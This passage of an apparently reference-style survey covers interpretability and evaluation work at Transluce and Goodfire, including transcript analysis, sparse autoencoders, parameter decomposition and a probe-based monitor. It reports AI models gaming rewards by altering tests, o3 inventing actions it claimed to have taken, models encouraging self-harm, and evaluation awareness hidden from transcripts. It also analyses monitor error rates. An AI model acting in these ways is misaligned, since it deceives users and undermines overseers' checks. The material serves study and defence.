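Language models also make mistakes when they read transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, complained that AI analysis agents often produced results that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Any tool of this type has the same weakness, though he wasn't talking about Docent in particular.

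Transluce introduced analysis plans in June 2026, while Docent was in public alpha, to make analysis easier to check (*Introducing Analysis Plans*). A plan is a sequence of steps, each of which either queries a database of runs or has a language model read transcripts with a written instruction. In an example from *Analysis Plans*, one step checks whether the agent in each transcript tried to open files that don't exist, and the next groups the failures by cause. Users can inspect the inputs, instructions and results at each step. Transluce has published an investigation of suspicious agent behaviour in the coding benchmark SWE-rebench as a worked example. Users can also ask a question in plain language, and Transluce says on its *Docent Agent* page that they will get a report that cites every run behind each claim.

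By Transluce's count, more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Apollo, METR, the investment firm Bridgewater and research groups at Princeton. Governments have also taken up transcript analysis. UK AISI has published a seven-step process for it, and *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, built its own tools to find agents cheating. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, used to lead CAISI.

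### What o3 claimed to have done

Transluce's most publicised finding came from testing OpenAI's o3 before its release. The model persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken to fulfil users' requests. A user who asks an agent to run a test may be worse off with an invented result than with a refusal. Technology news sites covered the finding, and Transluce says more people saw its report on social media than saw OpenAI's announcement of o3. Transluce has therefore at least once published a finding that was probably unwelcome to a lab that gave it early access.

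Other behaviours are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model encourages self-harm in only one reply out of 100,000, for example, trial and error gives almost no indication of which prompts make such a reply more likely. Transluce trains "investigator" agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. It guides them with an estimate called the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies fit a written description. The investigators found ordinary-looking prompts that led open-weight models to encourage self-harm.

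### Is reading transcripts interpretability?

Transluce launched in 2024 with three tools, two that dealt with neurons and one that searched for behaviours. As of 2026, Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes its main product as a behaviour analysis platform, and its job advertisement *AI Behavior Engineer* is for someone to measure and shape how models behave. In November, OpenAI chose Transluce to review its alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

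Access was probably the main reason for the shift to transcripts. Monitor needs a model's activations, which outsiders can get for Llama but not for GPT or Claude. A reader commenting on the founding letter immediately asked how the tools would work on closed models. Anyone who runs an agent has its transcripts, whichever company made the model. Demand also favors transcript tools, because a company with a failing agent will pay to find out why, while few people urgently need to know what a neuron in Llama responds to. Hugging Face lists 12 recent downloads for Transluce's 2024 explainer model and ten or fewer for each of its self-explanation models, though Transluce counts more than 12,000 downloads of its neuron descriptions.

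The founders might not call this drift. In their letter, they anticipated general tools for making sense of any large stream of data, including activations. The methods are also similar, since in both cases a language model proposes a description and the software tests it against examples. Transluce still works on model internals. It updated several self-explanation models in January 2026, and its MATS project list includes both interpretability and better judges for Docent.

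Docent is evaluation software, not mechanistic interpretability as Barez and colleagues define it, because it doesn't examine a model's internals. Evaluation software is the better tool for many problems, such as finding InterCode's missing packages, which reading neurons would not have revealed. But a transcript contains only what the agent wrote and did, so someone reading it would miss the unwritten evaluation awareness that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview. The 2024 letter proposed finding such hidden states by searching for moments when features related to deception are active inside a model but absent from its output. That would take Docent's scale and Monitor's access to model internals, and only the labs have both for the strongest models.

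## Goodfire: a company selling interpretability

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that sells tools for examining and editing the internals of AI models. It has raised $207 million from investors, more than Resolution's $160 million grant, whereas Transluce relies mostly on donations. Apollo and Transluce both found more demand for testing models' behaviour than for interpretability, so Goodfire's investors are betting on a market that those two have largely not pursued.

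### Founders, investors and missing sales figures

Eric Ho, Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam started Goodfire around June 2024. McGrath had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. Ho had founded RippleMatch, a recruiting start-up, where Balsam was the founding engineer (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire was already a public benefit corporation when it announced its $7M seed round, so it never needed to convert as Apollo did.

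Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describe the later funding rounds.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Some of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Juniper Ventures |
| April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, B Capital, Anthropic |
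| February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | Lightspeed, Menlo, Juniper, Salesforce Ventures, Eric Schmidt |

The third round valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) gives the wrong amount raised in its headline but the right one in its text. Among these investors, Juniper also backed Apollo's new company, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which paid for the 2025 review of the field's open problems.

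Existing shareholders led both later rounds. Menlo had taken part in the first round and B Capital in the second. They presumably know Goodfire's accounts better than new investors would, but their earlier shares also gain value on paper when a new round raises the price. The valuation is therefore weak evidence of customer demand.

None of the three funding announcements gives revenue or a number of customers. Podverse's notes to an interview with two Goodfire employees mention "real enterprise deployments" but give no number. Goodfire's backers instead argue that companies need interpretability. Yanda Erlich, a partner at B Capital and former executive at Weights & Biases, which sells software for tracking machine-learning experiments, recalls thousands of teams that could monitor their models but couldn't work out why they behaved as they did. Mehta (2025), in *Goodfire*, a company profile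 written for investors, cites a figure that 74% of companies had yet to show tangible value from AI in 2024, and blames this partly on the models being black boxes. But companies disappointed with AI won't necessarily pay for interpretability, since many may just need better data or a different task.

### From Ember to Silico

Goodfire's first flagship product was Ember, which gave customers programmable access to SAE features in open models. A customer picked a feature and turned it up or down while the model was answering, which researchers call steering. In the toy layer from the start of this reference, the French recipe had activations (1.2, 1.6, 0). Adding twice the "contract" pattern gives

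(1.2, 1.6, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (2.4, 1.6, 1.6)

and the SAE now reads both "French" and "contract" at strength 2. The later layers receive something that looks more like a French contract than a French recipe, and the model's answer should change accordingly.

Goodfire published SAEs for two of Meta's Llama models in January 2025, so outsiders could try this for free. According to its statement on safety, Goodfire had also worked with Haize Labs, which tests AI models for weaknesses, on using steering to find vulnerabilities.

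Steering is hard to charge for. Anyone who wants a more formal chatbot can ask for one in the prompt, and Neuronpedia lets visitors turn features up and down for free. EleutherAI also found, in an experiment with refusal features, that steering can lower a model's performance on harmless inputs. Steering would be worth paying for only where prompting fails and the side effects don't matter, and there may be few such cases.

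Goodfire seems to have dropped Ember because of this. The February 2026 funding announcement doesn't mention it, and describes a "model design environment" that Goodfire uses internally and sets up for customers. By September 2026 the product menu on Goodfire's website listed Silico, in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes Silico as a $1,000-a-month research agent that Goodfire built for its own researchers before deciding to sell it. Goodfire hasn't explained in its funding announcements how much of Ember remains in Silico.

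The likely buyer has changed too. Ember suited developers building applications on somebody else's model, while a research agent suits people who train or adapt their own. At $12,000 a year each, Goodfire would need more than 10,000 subscriptions to bring in $125 million a year, a tenth of its valuation. That is probably more than the number of full-time interpretability researchers in the world, so larger contracts would have to supply most of that income. In February 2026 Goodfire was looking for a few "design partners" who wanted custom models, and in May it announced a SOC 2 Type II certification, an auditor's report on security controls that big companies often require from suppliers.

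One of Goodfire's commercial jobs was detecting personal data for Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer. A customer's message to a chatbot may contain a name, an address or a phone number that the company doesn't want to store or pass on. A probe suits this task well because people can label clear examples of personal data, the model's activations carry information about what kind of word it is reading, and a false alarm usually does little harm, since the software only hides a harmless word. Goodfire's later monitor for AI agents is harder to get right because a false alarm may interrupt somebody's work.

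### What a DNA model has learned

Goodfire's other line of business is science. Some models now outperform human experts at narrow tasks in biology and materials research, and Goodfire hopes to extract what those models have learned. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic, the materials company Radical AI, and the Arc Institute, a biology research nonprofit in California.

Arc's model Evo 2 learned to predict the next letter in DNA sequences from a very wide range of organisms, without being told where genes begin or what any stretch of DNA does. Arc and Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, as researchers do with language models, but the features were harder to name. A person can recognize a "French" feature at once by reading the texts that activate it, but nobody can identify a DNA feature by reading a few thousand letters of sequence.

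So the researchers compared the features with annotations, which are biologists' records of what is where in a genome. Some features matched the boundaries between exons and introns (the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out). Others matched structural elements of proteins, sites where proteins attach to switch genes on or off, or prophages (viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome).

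This kind of comparison measures a feature's precision and recall. Suppose, for example, that the annotations mark 1,000 positions as viral and a feature is active at 900 positions, 800 of them marked. Its precision is 800/900, or 89%, and its recall is 800/1,000, or 80%. High scores on both are good evidence that Evo 2 represents viral DNA as something distinct, because the model was trained without the annotations.

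The other 100 positions may be mistakes, or they may be remains of viruses that biologists have missed. The annotations can't settle which, because they may be incomplete, so somebody has to look for other evidence, such as a related virus or a laboratory result. With this approach, the findings that are easy to check are the ones biologists already had. In the announcement of the second funding round, Arc's co-founder Patrick Hsu credited Goodfire's tools with extracting "novel biological concepts" from Evo 2, but the announcement doesn't name any.

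The Bristol group's randomised-network test would be useful here too. DNA has many statistical regularities, so an SAE trained on an untrained copy of Evo 2 might also find features that match some annotations. Only the features not found in the untrained copy would show what Evo 2 learned.

Goodfire's boldest scientific claim is that it identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It did this by applying interpretability methods to a model built by the company Prima Mente, which learns from epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active). Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large general model that people adapt to many tasks. It published the study in January 2026, a week before announcing the third round, and the announcement's text contains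 no accuracy figures.

The important test of a biomarker is whether it still separates patients from healthy people in a group that wasn't used to discover it, ideally one recruited by a different hospital. A model can learn differences in how two clinics handle blood samples, and an interpretability method would then accurately extract those differences. Explaining the signal helps, because a doctor who knows what the model is measuring can think of reasons unrelated to disease why it might differ between groups, but it doesn't replace testing on new patients.

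McGrath's earlier work on chess was much easier to verify. He co-authored a paper that extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster. Researchers can test whether a player's moves improve in new positions at almost no cost. Testing a claim about Alzheimer's requires blood samples and more time, so investors will have to wait longer to find out what this part of the business is worth.

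### A trillion parameters overnight

In early 2026, Goodfire's engineers set out to learn whether an outsider could study a model of roughly frontier size. They chose Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how they collected enough activations to train an SAE on the model.

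Training a useful SAE on a small model takes activations from tens of millions of tokens. Goodfire estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking would need billions, because larger models represent more concepts and finer distinctions. It recorded activations from one layer over 3 billion tokens, nearly half the length of the English Wikipedia. After compression, they took up about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the text of each token.

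Speed was the main obstacle. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as a naive rate, 3 billion tokens take about a year. Companies that run models for customers use inference servers, programs that process tokens much faster on the same GPUs, but the techniques that make these servers fast also make activations harder to collect. The servers combine tokens from unrelated requests into one long batch, cut long documents into chunks, and split the model across several GPUs, so no single GPU holds the complete activations.

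Goodfire modified SGLang, a free inference server, and kept the changes small:

- It ran the model only over text that already existed. Reading is much faster than writing because the server can process many tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones in order.
- It recorded activations at a point in the computation where the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, which avoided having to reassemble them.
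- It copied each batch of activations to spare memory on the GPU, and a separate process moved them to disk in the background while the model carried on.
- It stored a small label with each batch, so that another program could later work out which document and which word every activation came from.

One machine with eight GPUs reached 14,000 tokens a second, so ten machines can process 3 billion tokens in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would take close to a week on the same hardware. The company then trained the SAE and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model generated it.

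Six hours on 80 GPUs would cost about $1,400 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The true cost was much higher, since this leaves out the engineers' salaries, failed attempts, storage and the training of the SAE, and studying many layers would multiply it. An ordinary research grant could still cover the GPU time for the harvest itself. Expertise is scarcer, since few doctoral students know how to rewrite an inference server. A typical academic researcher can also use only about four GPUs at a time, too few to load the model as Goodfire ran it.

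Others outside the labs have since worked at this scale. A later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3*. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, has applied Anthropic's Jacobian Lens to Kimi K3. The lens is a trained probe that shows which words a model is likely to produce before it writes anything. Goodfire has also trained probes on Kimi K3.

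So size alone no longer stops outsiders from studying large models, provided somebody publishes the weights. The Goodfire report is much less informative about what outsiders learn from studying them. It shows some features and steering results but doesn't score how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. It also doesn't test whether a second SAE would find the same features, the problem Paulo and Belrose identified in a model with 8 billion parameters.

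### A monitor for cheating agents

Probes take less compute than SAEs, and Goodfire has used them to build a monitor for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. For example, an agent told to fix a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 and two other strong open models hacked their reward in 50–96% of runs on three common agent benchmarks.

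The behaviour Goodfire describes includes copying a known solution from memory after being told not to, and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as more blatant cheating. A stricter definition would presumably give a lower range.

To find an internal signal, the researchers wrote simple examples of code and compared activations with a method called difference in means. They calculate

d = (average activations on cheating examples) − (average activations on honest examples)

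and the resulting direction d points from honest towards cheating. Used like the multipliers in the toy layer's "contract" probe, it gives a score for how far any text leans towards cheating. The researchers then looked at which passages of ordinary internet text scored highest. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use, and another an AI that hid information in an image to cheat at a task. Neither is about the kind of code the researchers started from, so the direction seems to capture a fairly general idea of gaming a measure.

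The title's "Models know" is still a strong claim, since the signal may play no part in the decision to cheat. This hardly matters for a monitor, which only needs a signal that reliably accompanies cheating. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases missed by a language model reading the chain of thought, and that they generalized well beyond their training data.

In October 2026 a probe-based monitor from Goodfire became available on Baseten, a company that runs open models for other businesses. The monitor needs a model's activations, which Baseten has because it hosts the models. The monitor reportedly catches 94% of bad sessions, wrongly flags 8.7% of good ones, and costs $51 for 1,500 sessions, compared with $233, presumably for a language model to read them. There seems to be no independent test of it yet.

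How useful it is depends heavily on how common bad sessions are. If b is the share of sessions that are bad, the share of flags that are right is

0.94b / (0.94b + 0.087(1 − b))

For 100,000 sessions, this gives:

| Bad sessions | Caught | Good sessions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94 | 8,691 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 940 | 8,613 | 9.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,400 | 7,830 | 55% |
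| 1 in 2 | 47,000 | 4,350 | 92% |

If one session in a thousand is bad, 99% of flags are false. A company that stopped every flagged session would interrupt about one honest session in twelve and catch very few bad ones. Having people review the flags wouldn't work either, because 8,785 flags at five minutes each would take over 700 hours to read.

The monitor works better as a first filter, with a language model reading the sessions it flags. If one session in a thousand is bad, the monitor clears 91% of sessions, and only about one in 15,000 of those is bad. For 1,500 sessions, the monitor costs $51 and flags about 132, which a language model can read for roughly $20 more, or about 16 cents each. The total is $71, compared with $233 for having the language model read every session, but this approach misses 6% of the bad sessions plus any the language model misses among those flagged. Goodfire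 points out that a recent Anthropic investigation of security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. Having a language model read them all, at about 16 cents each, would cost about $75 million.

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes similar systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which a probe checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Both are meant to detect people misusing a model, for example to plan a cyberattack, whereas Goodfire's research is about models that cheat of their own accord.

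The monitor's flags look much more reliable during training. If half or more of the runs contain reward hacking, as Goodfire's own count suggests, at least nine flags in ten are right, and a developer can use them to find and repair the faulty tasks that reward cheating. That makes companies training their own agents the natural customers, though Goodfire also suggests pausing runs when the monitor catches a hack in progress.

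Both halves of this calculation assume that the two error rates stay the same wherever the monitor is used, which is probably optimistic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, found that probes generalised poorly when conditions changed in production, such as from short inputs to long ones. Agent sessions vary enormously in length. If the false-alarm rate doubled on long sessions, the cost of the second reader would double too, so a buyer would want to measure both rates on its own sessions before relying on the monitor.

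## Parameter decomposition: a method begun at Apollo and continued at Goodfire

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights that do a network's computing, whereas probes, SAEs and Goodfire's monitor work on its activations. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq began this work at Apollo and took it to Goodfire in 2025, after Apollo decided to concentrate on evaluations. Sharkey had supervised one of the early papers on SAEs, so the team knew SAEs well before moving away from them.

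### What a list of features leaves out

A description of activations can describe the data more than the network. Suppose researchers train a transcoder on a layer that only rotates its input. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input through a few active features. A small transcoder might find a feature for contracts, a larger one a feature for French contracts, and a still larger one a feature for French rental contracts. The list of features keeps growing because the text contains all these distinctions, even though the layer does only one thing.

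This problem is called feature splitting. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to explain why they turned to weights. They also point out that an SAE feature for Einstein lies close to features for physics and for German things, but the SAE treats them all as separate units and doesn't explain why they are close. They suspect that the network applies the same computation to all the physics-related directions, and that this would be visible only in the weights. Goodfire compares activations to a model's thoughts, and argues that reading the thoughts doesn't explain the computations behind them.

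### Three conditions

The team's first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in January 2025. It treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, θ, and looks for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length. If a network has learned that the sky is blue, one component might hold that fact, even if the relevant weights are scattered over several layers. Removing the component should change the output on inputs that require that fact and on no others.

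APD trains the components to meet three conditions:

- **Faithful.** The components must add up to the original weights: P₁ + P₂ + … = θ.
- **Minimal.** For any input x, a few components must reproduce the network's output: f(x; the k most important components) ≈ f(x; θ). APD estimates importance from gradients, which indicate how much the output would change if a component changed slightly.
- **Simple.** Each component should use as little machinery as possible. APD tries to keep the sum of rank(P) over the active components and all layers small.

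The rank of a matrix is the number of separate read-and-write operations it performs. A rank-one matrix reads one pattern from its input and writes one pattern to its output. Rank takes only whole-number values, which makes it awkward to train on, so APD minimises a smooth substitute, Σλᵖ, where each λ is the strength of one operation and p is between 0 and 1.

### Five features in two neurons

Toy networks let researchers check the answer. One standard toy has to pass five input features through two neurons and recover them on the other side. It computes

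output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where x holds the five features, W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. These weights are rounded and made up for illustration:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.2 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

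The five columns, plotted as arrows, point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If only feature 2 is on, at strength 1, the neurons hold (0.37, 1.14). Multiplying this vector by each column gives 0.44, 1.44, 0.45, −1.17 and −1.16. With b at −0.45, the output is 0.99 for feature 2 and zero for the rest, so the network has stored five features in two neurons.

A correct decomposition has five components, one per column. The second is W with every column except feature 2's set to zero. The components add up to W, each has rank one, and the second alone still gives 0.99 when only feature 2 is on.

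Other ways of splitting W fail one of the conditions. Keeping W whole is faithful and needs only one component, but that component has rank two. Splitting W into its two rows gives two simple components, but nearly every input needs both. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, can't find the answer because it returns at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

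APD found the five columns, but only after careful tuning. Its components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 10% too short, a shrinkage similar to that in SAEs. In a second toy model, a network with 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, and APD found a component for each.

APD was impractical for anything larger than toy models. Every component is as big as the whole network, so 10,000 components would take 10,000 times the memory. Researchers also had to choose k, the number of active components, in advance, and the results were very sensitive to that choice. They could count the features in a toy model, but nobody knows the right k for a language model.

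### Testing random removals

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced most of this machinery. The method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can group into larger components afterwards. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million weights, but each rank-one subcomponent takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store.

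SPD also drops k. A small network learns to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove any amount of it without affecting the output. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 0.95 therefore keeps at least 95% of its strength, and one with g = 0 gets a random multiplier between 0 and 1. The training loss has three main parts:

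- the difference between the output with these random multipliers and the original output
- a penalty on the sum of gᵖ, which pushes SPD to treat as much as possible as removable
- the faithfulness condition from APD.

In the five-feature toy model, when only feature 2 is on, g = 1 for the second column and g = 0 for the other four. Multiplying those four columns by any numbers between 0 and 1 leaves the output unchanged.

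The random multipliers make this a stricter test than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. For example, SPD would usually catch two subcomponents that cancel each other out, where removing both has no effect but removing either one ruins the output. The test also discourages feature splitting. If a decomposition kept two copies of column 2, one for strong inputs and one for weak inputs, and marked only one as needed at a time, the multipliers would leave the other copy partly switched on and the output would be wrong.

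SPD matched the toy networks' weights more closely than APD. In this table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Toy network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 neurons | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 neurons | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Bushnaq and colleagues give several reasons why SPD was easier to train. It doesn't require guessing k or estimating importance from gradients. Every subcomponent can learn from every input, so training can correct a wrong guess about its importance. Rank-one subcomponents also need no simplicity penalty, which had conflicted with faithfulness and probably caused the shrinkage.

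The two methods gave different results for the 50-neuron network. APD split its output weights into 100 components, while SPD put them in one large component. The researchers now think APD's result was wrong because k was badly chosen, but they were originally unsure what the right answer was. If experts can be unsure about a network they designed, checking a decomposition of a language model will be much harder.

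### A language model with 67 million parameters

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the independent researchers Christensen and Smith took SPD a step towards real models by applying it to GPT-2 small. They used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents, though such a small sample reveals very little of a model. When they suppressed the direction of one subcomponent that was active on "Woods", the model became much less likely to answer "golf" but could still name Woods when asked for a famous golfer.

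Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the first decomposition of a whole language model in April 2026, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They had trained the model, which had four layers and 67 million parameters, on part of EleutherAI's dataset, the Pile. They left out the tables that convert words to numbers and back, and split the other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use, and an average of 205 were needed per token.

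The new method, VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), searches for the most damaging removals as well as making random ones. An optimiser adjusts the multipliers of subcomponents marked as unimportant to damage the output as much as possible, and the decomposition is trained to withstand this. VPD also penalises subcomponents that are active too often, which discourages combining unrelated functions in one subcomponent.

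The researchers tested how much of the model the decomposition captured by running the decomposed model with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute the original model had used when it performed as well as each of these versions.

| Subcomponents used | Prediction loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
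| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| The needed ones only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The results in the last column look poor because the later stages of training bring small gains. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, while VPD replaced nearly all of its model. The comparison is loose because the two models differ greatly in size.

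VPD also showed little feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use (counted slightly differently) stayed at 6,500–7,000, while transcoders used nearly every extra feature they were given. VPD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this lead disappeared when the researchers trained both for the same objective.

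The most useful result may concern attention, the part of a language model that lets each word draw on earlier ones. Attention is divided into parallel units called heads, and SAE-like methods have had trouble with computations spread over several of them. VPD found a pair of subcomponents, active on nearly every token, that direct attention to the last few words. The pair works across several heads, including one that researchers would normally have labelled the "previous token head". Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words, while removing most other subcomponents of the same kind had very little effect on it.

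### Small explanations that break

The researchers want to explain a model's behaviour on one input at a time and then combine the explanations into an account of the whole model. This works only if the subcomponents needed for one input don't interfere with another, so it matters whether a search can find removals that damage the model. The decomposition held up fairly well against a 20-step search, with predictions diverging from the original model's by 0.83 (0 means identical). The divergence rose to 25 at 160 steps and 40 at 320, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents can drastically change the model's predictions.

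Bushnaq and colleagues say full robustness isn't the goal, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that aren't doing anything useful. But they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, which is a serious gap in a method that depends on robustness.

Their study of closing brackets illustrates the problem. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. An explanation with 14 subcomponents reproduces the prediction but fails completely under the search for damaging removals. For the shorter text "< u", an explanation built to withstand the search has 162 subcomponents. The team argued in a post, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), that results like this cast doubt on most other methods for finding the part of a network behind a behaviour. The warning matters even to people who never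 use VPD, because small, tidy explanations are easier to publish.

Even the larger explanations show only which subcomponents influence which others. Nobody can calculate the model's output from them without the model itself.

If the subcomponents are real parts of the model's program, a person should be able to edit one by hand. The researchers changed a subcomponent active on the first character of emoticons so that the model would complete them all as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but a conventional small add-on trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. When trained on only 10 examples, the add-on still did better than the hand edit on nearby text but disturbed the model more elsewhere. The researchers admit that they picked a task that suited their method.

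### Does it work on larger models?

In their May 2026 post, the team called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". The evidence for this is thin. A model of 67 million parameters is about 15,000 times smaller than Kimi K2 Thinking, from which Goodfire collected activations in early 2026. VPD also has to decompose a model through its final output, so every training step runs the model several times, and the search for damaging removals adds more computation.

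The first outside test of VPD went badly. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) at the University of Florida applied it to one weight matrix from each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They asked a language model to find the intruder among five texts, the other four of which activated a given subcomponent. For subcomponents of Google's Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 20% of the time with VPD, the rate expected from guessing, and 62% of the time with the group's own method, ASPD.

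Cao and colleagues think VPD performs poorly because its training signal comes mostly from the model's final output and passes back through all the later layers. ASPD gets its signal directly from the output of the matrix under study and ties each subcomponent to a feature in the activations. Adding a local signal to VPD improved its results, but they were still worse than ASPD's.

This comparison comes from the designers of a rival method, and VPD may need tuning that its inventors would do better. ASPD gets its results by dropping the requirements that subcomponents add up to the original weights and withstand independent removals, which had mixed or negative effects in the group's tests. Those requirements were the main protection against feature splitting, so ASPD may bring back the problem that led Sharkey's team to give up on activations, though its subcomponents are readable in a model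 of realistic size.

Later methods are less sensitive to settings than APD, but the problem remains. SPD's results on its deeper toy networks varied with the random seed, and VPD balances five losses. The VPD researchers also raise a more basic doubt in a footnote, that a large network may not have a single correct set of mechanisms to find.

### Three researchers, two employers

Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey co-wrote all three main papers, and took fifteen months to get from toy models with a handful of features to a small language model. Working outside the labs and universities probably helped them at the start. Apollo's previous interpretability method had failed partly because the team moved to large models too soon. This time the researchers stayed with toy models until they had a method that recovered the right answer, and put conceptual progress ahead of efficiency. A product team would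 have had trouble justifying that, since customers have no use for decompositions of toy models.

But a lab or a university could have given them the same freedom. The toy experiments needed little computing power, and a doctoral student could have published them. Labs also fund slow research when they believe in it, but Anthropic's interpretability team was building its circuit tracing on transcoders at the time, so a rival approach might have been harder to staff there. The best case for independence is that it let a small group pursue an alternative to the labs' preferred method.

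The lack of customers also left parameter decomposition with no obvious place at Apollo once the organisation chose to focus on evaluations, and the work might have ended there if the researchers had found jobs separately. They moved to Goodfire together, which kept their unwritten knowledge of how to tune the method in one place. Goodfire added money and staff, and it has a commercial reason to want reliable ways of editing weights. The 2026 paper has four authors from Goodfire, three from MATS and one independent researcher.

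The team also published its code and developed SPD in the open, so Christensen, on a research fellowship, and Smith could contribute to it. Outsiders could therefore continue the work if Goodfire lost interest. But if the poor results in Florida came from tuning, much of what makes the method work is still known only to a few people at one company.

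## Goodfire's use of interpretability in training

Goodfire wants to use SAEs, probes and parameter decomposition during training to control what a model learns. Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, set out this programme, called intentional design, in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It appeared on 5 February 2026, the day Goodfire announced its third funding round. Safety researchers objected almost at once, because many of them hope to use the same tools to check models after training.

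Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. In April 2025 this process failed to catch that a ChatGPT update flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI learned of the problem from users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* attributes the failure to OpenAI knowing little about what its training was changing inside the model.

### Choosing what to learn from an example

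Each training example produces a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to improve the model's performance on that example. McGrath illustrates this with a text in which someone does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate.

To separate the two lessons, Goodfire compares the gradient with the features of an SAE. For each feature it calculates

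score = average over tokens of (feature's strength × overlap between its pattern and the gradient)

In the toy layer, the French contract had "French" at strength 2 and "contract" at strength 1. Suppose training pushes its activations in the direction (0.3, 0.4, 0). "French" scores 2 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 1.0, and "contract" scores 1 × (0.6 × 0.3) = 0.18. A developer who wanted better legal drafting could see from these scores that the example mostly teaches French.

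Goodfire plans to have a language model read such scores for every example and decide which lessons to keep. Simply deleting a lesson's part of the gradient fails because the model learns to be a pirate through other layers. McGrath calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. He prefers methods that change what the model has reason to learn. One is inoculation prompting, which other researchers developed. If a training task accidentally rewards cheating, the developer tells the model that cheating is allowed there, so a model that cheats doesn't also learn to ignore instructions.

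McGrath writes that algorithms exist for selecting parts of a gradient, but his essay doesn't describe Goodfire's. The selection also depends on the feature labels, and sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features. He adds that the meaning of a model's components can change during training, so a tool that was accurate at the start may become inaccurate.

### Rewarding good corrections

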